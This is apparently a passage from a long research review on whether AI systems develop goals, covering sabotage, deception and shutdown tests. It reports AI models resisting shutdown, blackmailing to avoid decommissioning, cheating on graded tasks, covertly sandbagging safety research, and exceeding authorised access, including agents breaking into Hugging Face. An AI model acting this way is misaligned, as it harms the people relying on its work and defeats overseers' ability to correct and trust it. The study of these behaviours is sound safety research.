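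If an assistant's goals are those of a character, they may be familiar ones. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from alien drives. This would give an AI system another reason to behave as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The character might resist being switched off because characters in stories usually don't want to die, not because it had worked out that survival would serve some further goal.

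Stories about AI may influence models particularly strongly. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed it by writing that the goal was making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and likely that the model had picked it up from writing about dangerous AI. If so, the answer is poor evidence that the model wants to make paperclips, but it shows that a model can play the role of a machine that does.

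Marks and colleagues don't know whether the assistant character accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour. The network might run the character as an operating system runs a program, with no aims of its own. At the other extreme, the network might have alien aims and play the assistant only while that serves them. In an intermediate case, training a chatbot to keep users engaged could produce a simple mechanism that tries out different personalities until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then be steering towards engagement, even if none of the personalities wanted it.

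The evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. A base model behaves this way, and the behavior shows no sign of aims outside the assistant's role. In another test, a user message said that a coin toss would decide between a pleasant task and a harmful one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued that message, it reported the pleasant outcome 88% of the time and the harmful outcome 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. Training had evidently given the model a preference that also affected what it wrote as the user.

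Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters the model has already learned where it can, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But they point out that networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. Those networks had no human characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without imitation. More reinforcement learning could produce more of this behaviour in language models too.

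### Does understanding an instruction make a system safer?

In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of Soares's example about curing cancer, the system gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Stories like this assume a machine that takes its instruction literally and ignores everything its users forgot to mention.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, considers agents that reason with a language model and store their goals, plans and observations as ordinary text. People can give such an agent a goal in words, without reducing it to a formula, and can read its plans. Language models are also good at working out what people have left unsaid. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent is therefore much less likely to pursue a badly stated goal regardless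 of the consequences.

Thorstad takes up this argument and adds a small test. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused because the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad makes a similar point about goals that go wrong in new situations. A simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests, and any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

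But someone can understand a norm without wanting to follow it. A good fraudster, for example, knows what the victim expects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model's reasoning in a fictional test. An AI agent with the goal of serving American interests learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to decommission it. The model writes that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but decides to do so anyway because decommissioning would permanently end its ability to serve its goal.

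The comparison isn't exact, because the two were different models and GPT-4o only had to tell Thorstad what it would do, while this model had to act, with a strongly worded goal and a threat to its existence. But the comparison shows that a model can recognise the moral objection to a plan and still carry it out.

Understanding can even help a system find excuses for harm. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those* reports that, in experiments by Chloe Li and colleagues, models that had learned only a list of rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. A model might, for example, describe its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent, an argument that would be unlikely to occur to a machine that understood only literal instructions.

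Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is strongest against Russell's scenario, in which things go wrong because people leave something out of an instruction. It is less reassuring about systems that know what people want but have acquired some other aim in training.

### Does imitating a planner require planning?

Shah gave imitation as an example of how a machine could act in the world without being goal-directed. The machine would do whatever the person it learned from would do. A commenter on his post replied that this works only in familiar situations. Suppose a model has learned to imitate a ship's captain, and the ship gets trapped in ice for the first time. None of the captain's past orders fit, so to predict the next one well, the model has to work out which options might get the crew home, as the captain would.

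Shah answered that people are only partly goal-directed, so a good imitation of a person would be too. Another commenter noted that a cleverer captain gets better at achieving personal goals, while a cleverer imitator should only get better at predicting what the original captain would do. This difference could matter more as AI improves.

The discussion also exposed a weakness in the idea that an imitator's goals are only borrowed. Suppose the captain hunts whales for years, then stops hunting to study them. A model that stopped learning before the change would probably go on hunting, unless it had also learned how the captain makes such decisions. Shah accepted this, and said he had imagined a system that keeps learning from the person. Today's models are somewhere in between, since they can follow new instructions but what they learned in training remains in their weights.

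Working out how to reach a goal is different from having that goal, but the difference matters less when a model's output is an action. A system that reliably does what a determined captain would do, even in situations no captain has faced, is goal-directed in the ordinary sense for as long as the imitation lasts. Under the simulator account, we then have to predict which characters a system will imitate and for how long.

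### What does training on long tasks reward?

Nate Soares argued in a 2023 essay that the ability to complete long tasks is closely connected to the tendency to want things. He used "want" to describe behaviour and made no claim about feelings. Long tasks bring surprises, so to complete many different ones, a system has to notice when its plan has failed, find another, and keep working toward the same result. Anyone watching would naturally say that it wanted the result.

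A simple calculation shows why training might favour such a system. Suppose a task has 20 obstacles, any one of which can cause failure. A system with a 90% chance of overcoming each obstacle will finish the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If it improves to 99%, it will finish about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Training that rewards only finished tasks therefore strongly favours anything that helps the system past obstacles.

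Yudkowsky and Soares developed this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of their examples is a hacking exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a secret piece of text. Because of a mistake, the server wasn't running. o1 searched the network, found a badly configured control program that was not part of the exercise, and used it to start the server with an added command to print the secret. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training on hard problems rewards this sort of persistence wherever it appears, and that the drives this training creates need not be the ones developers intended.

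This is a good argument that training will produce search and consistency. It is weaker evidence about horizon, or about whether a goal belongs to the system or its user. o1's task ended once it had the text, so it had no reason to collect more servers afterwards. The word "obstacle" also covers both a fault in a program and a manager who says no. Training will reward fixing the fault and ignoring the manager alike if the scoring process doesn't distinguish between them, but if it does, developers can penalise the system for ignoring people.

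In practice, scoring is often bad. Some automatically graded tasks are faulty or impossible, so a model can earn the reward only by cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst such tasks they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on tests in dozens of ways. But when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot, or tried to persuade it to escape onto the internet, it refused as reliably as the ordinary model. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

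So training had produced a strong disposition to succeed by any means, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but only in situations that looked like graded tasks. That limit fits another view of reinforcement learning better than theirs.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, set out this view in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. The network doesn't have to represent the reward or have it as a goal. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it picks up litter. Training may strengthen the robot's tendency to approach litter it sees without creating a desire to have the button pressed, especially if the robot never gets to press the button itself.

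In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod (2023) draws on related work by Turner and Quintin Pope to argue that intelligent systems have values that influence their decisions in particular contexts, rather than one unchanging final goal. On this view, training strengthens or weakens each value. DragonGod's main evidence comes from mammals. Fear, play and friendship helped their ancestors reproduce, but mammals now seem to value such things for their own sake.

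If survival and resources keep helping a system earn rewards, training might lead it to value them for their own sake. It would then seek them without calculating how they serve a final goal, and would keep seeking them when they no longer did. But a system whose values operate only in certain contexts may have no interest in power outside them.

One commenter replied to DragonGod that an agent with values of this kind could still be quite goal-directed, because its values would gradually stop working against each other even if they never merged into a single utility function. Another expected reinforcement learning to give a model more focused aims, since a reward for finishing a task is a much narrower target than predicting every sort of text. DragonGod described the post as low-confidence speculation and called for research into which kinds of training make systems more coherent.

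Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that a system will seek reward, but it doesn't show that the system will have no goals. Instrumental convergence requires only that the system have some goal that power would help it achieve. Hacker Opus may also be an exception to Turner's argument. Its behaviour depended on whether it could see a grader, as we would expect if it had come to care about its grade. But a habit of cheating triggered by seeing a grader would look the same, and we can't tell from Astral Codex Ten's account which it was.

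### Goals that end with the episode

Shah had a different reason to doubt that reinforcement learning would produce lasting goals. Developers usually divide training into episodes, such as one game or one programming task, and add up the rewards within each episode. Shah therefore expected a system to be goal-directed only until the end of the current episode.

A commenter suggested that training would select against goals that reach beyond the episode. In the commenter's argument, an agent that can complete ten small jobs in an episode completes only eight if it spends a fifth of its time earning money for later episodes, so training makes that tendency less common.

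Another commenter doubted this, arguing that a system might learn to value working programs without learning that programs in future episodes don't count. In many training environments, nothing carries over from one episode to the next, so an agent that cared about later episodes could do nothing for them. It would complete ten jobs just like an agent that cared only about the current episode, and training couldn't distinguish the two. The difference might appear only after developers gave the agent a permanent memory and a bank account.

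An agent could also complete all ten jobs while hiding a long-term goal, as Ngo and colleagues predicted, but only if it already had such a goal and knew a lot about its situation. Episodic training thus removes the pressure to develop long-term goals and penalises those that interfere with the task, but it doesn't reliably prevent those that don't.

Training episodes also vary in length. An agent that trains on five-day projects can learn to protect its work for five days, which may be long enough to give it a reason to resist interruption. If developers want agents to run a business for a year, they may eventually want to train them on results that take months to appear.

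### Do trained dispositions carry over to new situations?

Hacker Opus's habits stayed mostly within graded tasks, while the models trained on insecure code behaved worse in general. A forecast about goals has to allow for both possibilities, because a disposition that appears in only one kind of situation is much less of a goal than one that appears in all of them.

Kutasov and colleagues studied this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training meant to improve its behaviour. They then tested it in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows the approximate average rate at which it did so. A token is a word or part of a word.

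| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training the model on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests helped surprisingly little on its own. Training it on conversations in which it only helped somebody else decide what to do worked as well as 28 times as much training on the dilemmas themselves. The advice conversations also led to the best results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Earlier training on dilemmas like those in the tests had not improved results on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone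 in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures arose because safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so a model given tools in a dramatic situation fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI behaves in stories. They therefore trained a model on documents they had written about the character they wanted Claude to have, and on stories they had written about admirable AI systems. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

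OpenAI researchers have reported similar effects from adding a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and fairness to a model's usual reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, and training on health conversations alone made it less likely to cheat on unrelated tasks. Later training on harmful examples also eroded the traits less than it eroded good behaviour in an ordinary model.

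Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gives a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AIs attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues selected the most successful of many methods, so their results show that dispositions can carry over, but not that they usually do.

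What a model learns depends on more than the behaviour in its training examples. In an experiment by Li's team, two copies of a model learned the same preferences about cheese. One had previously been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to valuing affordability. The Decoder reports that the first copy went on to favour pro-American policies, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion. Developers could not have predicted this difference from the copies' answers about cheese alone.

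These findings apply to unwanted goals as well as wanted ones, because training changes a network's weights in the same way for both. If a small amount of advice about ethics can change how a model acts in a crisis, a small amount of training that happens to reward ruthlessness might too. Bad traits may also survive attempts to remove them, if good ones can. And if most dispositions stay in the contexts where a model learned them, this would limit both a developer's attempts to give the model good character and any drive to succeed at all costs.

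Unwanted dispositions can also be hard to trace. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that this could pass on a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of questions, removing the questions and their answers from the training data didn't eliminate the tendency, but having a different model answer the same questions did. Developers therefore can't rely on deleting suspicious-looking examples. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a more direct method, which measures which pressures in reinforcement learning make a particular trait more common.

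Anyone who predicts that a drive to finish tasks will spread to every setting, but that good character won't spread beyond the settings it was trained in, has to explain the difference. One possible explanation comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that good behaviour carried over better when the training was more varied. They also note that developers are rapidly expanding the range of tasks they use to make models more capable. A habit that all those tasks teach, such as continuing until the job is done, might therefore spread further than restraint practised in fewer settings. Their improvements did survive further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

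## What do experiments on current models show about their goals?

Nobody can yet read a goal directly from a language model's weights, so researchers look for signs of one in how the model behaves. Some check whether its choices are consistent with each other, or whether its mistakes go in the same direction each time. Others measure how hard it works towards a goal they have given it, or watch what it does when someone is about to switch it off. A model can score highly on one of these tests and poorly on another.

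### Do a model's choices fit together?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

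The team then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. A model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way, so each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two outcomes have average utilities of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference is 0.6 and its standard deviation is √0.36 = 0.6, so the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the preferences are fairly consistent.

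Larger models made choices that fitted a utility function more closely, and they had fewer circular preferences like the fruit trader's. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

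Some of the tests measured something closer to instrumental convergence. They used 20 small scenarios in which some starting points were more likely than others to lead to a good result, with a 70% chance for one and 20% for another, for example. The larger the model, the more it valued starting points by where they were likely to lead, which is how someone would value a means to an end. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

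Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, but this preference did not grow with model size. Most of the larger models disfavoured power gained by force. So larger models had more consistent preferences but did not favour power more, which fits the earlier point that coherence alone doesn't imply convergence. The results on goal preservation were less reassuring, because larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had reversed their strongest preferences. The team added that this doesn't show models actively resist such changes.

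One test of how much models value the future offered them a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If a dollar loses about 9% of its value over the first month, a hyperbolic discounter values a dollar in 60 months at 1/(1 + 0.1 × 60), or 14 cents. Someone who cut the value by 9% every month would put it at a third of a cent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that such models put considerable weight on the future. But people also discount hyperbolically, and a model could reproduce their answers without planning anything five years ahead.

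### Do the preferences survive rewording?

Researchers asked GPT-4o many questions about which of two pieces of news it would prefer. The utilities fitted to its answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though nobody had asked it to make that trade. Critics doubted that the answers would mean the same thing in a different setting. One critic ran a similar comparison and found that GPT-4o valued one atheist life as highly as 5.9 Christian lives, but the ratio fell to 1.4 when the critic reworded the question to say who would be saved and who would die. A member of the original team replied that the two wordings describe different situations, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. Letting a model reason before answering also brought the ratios much closer to 1.

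Other researchers have found similar instability. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) presented moral choices to models in several phrasings and found inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have hidden. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently depending on the job they are assigned. A goal that changes with the assigned job is a weak basis for predicting what the same model will do in other settings.

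A model's stated preferences may be consistent but have little effect on its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. But the study found a gap between these preferences and how the models behaved when a preferred outcome was offered as an incentive. Many people are like this too, and may say they care more about pandas than frogs but work no harder for a panda charity than for a frog charity.

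*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from the choices. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. So there seems to be some order in how models act, but questionnaires may not be a good way to find it. The inferred preferences were also specific to each task, whereas a final goal in Bostrom's sense would apply across many tasks.

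### Systematic and random errors

Another approach is to look at how models fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while an unreliable one should fail in different ways. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and we ask three systems the question four times each.

| System | Answers | Average | Systematic error | Random error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
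| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 20% |

The systematic part of the error is the squared distance between the average answer and the right one, which statisticians call squared bias. The random part is the variance, the average squared distance between each answer and the system's average answer. The two parts add up to the average squared error. System C's four squared errors are 1, 9, 1 and 9, which average 5, the sum of a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1.

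In a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (*The Hot Mess of AI*, 2026) measured the random share for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering science questions, fixing computer programs, and answering questions about AI risk. The team usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task and adapted the formula to multiple-choice answers and program tests.

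The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were substantially more random.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models had more systematic errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share of errors stayed level or rose with size, though these results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their systematic error faster than their random error. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep pursuing it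 over many steps.

Averaging several attempts removes much of the random error. With four attempts, system C's random error would fall from 1 to 0.25, while its systematic error would stay at 4. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

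They caution that their tasks had clear right answers and that they saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve.

### Did the study overstate its case?

RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected to the word "incoherence", which the paper's first version used for the random share of error. Suppose a weak model has a systematic error of 9 and a random error of 9, and a strong one has 0.01 and 0.09. The strong model's total error is 180 times smaller, but its random share is 90%, compared with 50% for the weak model. By this measure the strong model is less coherent, and a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. A high random share is therefore no evidence that a system is bad at pursuing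 goals.

RobertM also argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that nobody could draw conclusions about superintelligence from them. One of the researchers replied with an apology for the accompanying blog post, which they had written much more hastily than the paper and have since corrected. The current paper calls the measure "error-incoherence". But the researcher defended the results, noting that larger or more intelligent systems made more random errors in two of the three main comparisons. One was the experiment with small networks. The other was a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, organisations and AI models, which is poor evidence about how a future machine will behave.

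The finding about longer tasks is stronger, but it has an alternative explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument for a given question may plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

RobertM also complained that the study assumes away systems that deliberately deceive people. The researcher replied that such a system would repeatedly cause the same unwanted result, which would show up as systematic error. That is right if the system acts on its goal during the test, but one that behaved perfectly until after its release would make no errors to classify.

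The measure also compares separate attempts, and the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't studied whether errors within a single attempt are consistent. Suppose five copies of an agent each pursue a different wrong goal until the job ends. Their errors would count as mostly random, even though each copy was goal-directed throughout. The study does provide some evidence against one stable, unwanted goal that appears in every attempt.

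### How much effort do models put into a given goal?

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a formal measure of goal-directedness, based on how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. Suppose a robot mouse repeatedly chooses between two doors, one of which leads to cheese. An observer with no theory about the mouse gives each door a probability of 50%. If the mouse picks the cheese door 90% of the time, an observer who assumes that it pursues cheese imperfectly can give that door a probability of 90%. This assumption improves the prediction by about 0.53 bits of information per choice. The improvement would be one bit if the mouse always picked the cheese door, and zero if it picked that door half the time.

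This measure quantifies Fernandez's idea that a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser helps us predict it. But a system can score highly without any search or planning. For example, a thermostat would score well if we assumed its goal was a steady temperature.

The measure also can't distinguish a mouse that doesn't care about cheese from one that can't smell it. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate willingness from ability. They estimated how well models could do each part of a task, then checked whether the models fully used those abilities on the whole task. Suppose a model can measure and stack blocks well enough that it should be able to build a 50-centimetre tower, while stacking blocks at random would give 20 centimetres. If the model skips most of the measuring and builds a 40-centimetre tower,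 it has achieved (40 − 20)/(50 − 20), or two-thirds, of the improvement it was capable of.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed, meaning that they did not fully use their abilities to pursue the goal they were given. Those models are now more than a year old, and developers have good commercial reasons to improve on this, since customers want agents that finish their tasks. The test also covers only goals that a user supplies, so a model could use all its abilities to build a tower when asked and still not object to someone knocking it down.

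*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined one agent. Its performance held up when the researchers changed how a task looked without making it harder, and when reaching the goal required an intermediate step. This suggests the agent was doing more than repeating a familiar routine. But irrelevant features that looked like goals could distract it. The researchers also searched the network's internal activity for information about the goal, before and after the model had reasoned. They warn that consistent failure on such tests may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

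### Do models protect themselves?

Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models would resist being switched off. They gave each model a series of questions and told it, partway through, that asking for the next question would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models resisted, and how often they did so depended on how clearly the instructions told them to allow the shutdown.

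*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the experiment is strong evidence about cases where the shutdown request and the reasons for it are both clear. A model that is asked to finish a set of questions and then told about a shutdown has to work out which message matters more. An office worker could face the same problem if the boss wanted a report that night and the caretaker said the building closed at six. Staying late would show that the worker took the report seriously, not that they wanted to remain in the building.

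Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) tested more broadly for sabotage by placing Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them some incentive to undermine the work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The researchers attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness", in which a model became too absorbed in a role or pursued its task too hard. Because the situations were designed to tempt the models, this rate doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. If one ordinary run in 10,000 presented a similar temptation, a million runs would contain 100 temptations and about two or three acts of sabotage.

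In some tests, the scenario probably pushed models towards bad behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, for example, the model read that every alternative, such as appealing to the chief executive, was impossible or had already failed. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* describes a similar test, which the company ran before Anthropic published its method and which had notably different results. Claude Opus 4 recognised Scale's early versions as tests and said so in its reasoning. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because the story seems to call for a villain.

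Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory. They looked for sabotage of safety research and checked whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. In case studies that Anthropic published in 2026, several models interfered with a project without permission but told people what they had done. These models still overstepped their limits, but their openness fits poorly with a hidden plan to escape control.

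Even covert misbehaviour can have a motive other than self-preservation. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports an OpenAI experiment with matched programming tasks. Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when the researchers described the work as improving AI's capabilities, but about 10% when they described it as safety research. Its reasoning usually showed no sign that it was holding back. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which would take it from about six percentage points to nine.

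Whatever its cause, this behavior was bad for the safety researchers who relied on the model's work. A system that wanted to keep humans from controlling AI might behave this way, but Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of strategy. He suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious and didn't want to refuse openly. The effect of the instruction to be careful fits that explanation.

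### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Google's findings on sabotage are somewhat reassuring, but Argon is much more likely than its predecessors to notice that it is being tested. According to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results. Zvi quotes reasoning in which the model decided against a forbidden shortcut because it didn't want to become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The model made the right choice, but its reason might not apply when it doesn't expect its behaviour to end up in a paper. We know the reason only because the model wrote it down, and many experiments on goals rely on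 models' written reasoning in the same way. Zvi quotes Google as saying that it avoids training models directly against its monitors, so that this reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) acknowledges that, without further safeguards, the model may be approaching the level at which it could undermine or evade human oversight.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse in the company's own tests, and in September OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it scored worse than the previous version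 on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was also less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards only finished tasks makes this harder. Everitt and colleagues would probably count the model's extra effort as greater goal-directedness, but the model was also less likely to stay within the user's limits.

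The UK's AI Security Institute had already seen something similar in GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6.1 was based on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in the institute's simulated security exercises, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute gave a smaller set of tests. In some runs GPT-6 Astra continued after being told that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its limits and took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

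The institute noted that OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off and that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. Neither caveat explains what happened at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test while trying to complete it, broke into outside accounts and gained access to the platform's systems. Eastern Eye reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved. They acquired access and resources that nobody had given them, as Omohundro's argument would predict. But they did so to complete an assigned task, so the incident is evidence that a temporary, assigned goal can be enough to produce this behaviour, not that the agents had a goal that would have outlasted the test.

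### From present models to later ones

These experiments support some parts of the goal-directedness premise much better than others. Current models have fairly consistent preferences when researchers keep the question format fixed, but less consistent ones when the wording or the task changes. They work hard at tasks people give them, and some of the newest will exceed their authority to finish. They sometimes interfere with being switched off, but how often they do so varies greatly with the model and the instructions. None of the experiments found a lasting goal that a model pursued across unrelated tasks.

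*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes three claims: some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations, some future systems will do so unless developers intervene substantially, and some will do so even when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Experiments on current models are direct evidence only for the first. To establish the third, we would need to know that the tendency will survive better training and clearer instructions, and that it will persist when much more is at stake than an unfinished set of questions.

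Researchers disagree about how much trends can help predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems. The researcher who answered RobertM expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict it better than thought experiments do, since similar trends in models' overall performance have often held from toy systems up to large ones. A commenter on the same post replied that the original argument about coherence was never about any particular type of model. In the commenter's view, a system that can carry out long, complex plans must be coherent enough to do so, and if today's models aren't, developers will add whatever is missing.

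Trends in behaviour can also change quickly. The attack rate the institute measured rose from zero to 29.2% over three OpenAI models, and GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research when GPT-5.6 Sol had not. Tests of the earlier models alone would have given little reason to predict either result. These behaviours could also become less common, because OpenAI is now investigating what caused the problems in GPT-6.1 and can train against them. When companies refuse to release models with these faults, their competitors' customers also have less reason to accept them.

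Better behaviour in tests will be harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tempting situations it believes are real and in none that it believes are tests. If it recognises half of its tests, researchers will see a rate of 5%. If its successor has the same tendency but recognises 95% of its tests, researchers will see a rate of 0.5% and may conclude that the problem has almost gone.

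These experiments measure horizon less than any other property, although the calculation about being switched off showed how much it matters. Apart from the questions about delayed money, nearly all the experiments concern a single answer or a single job. An agent that would protect a five-year project and one that would drop it on request may behave identically in a test that lasts an afternoon. Developers could learn more by giving agents a memory, a budget and several months of work, and then cancelling the project.
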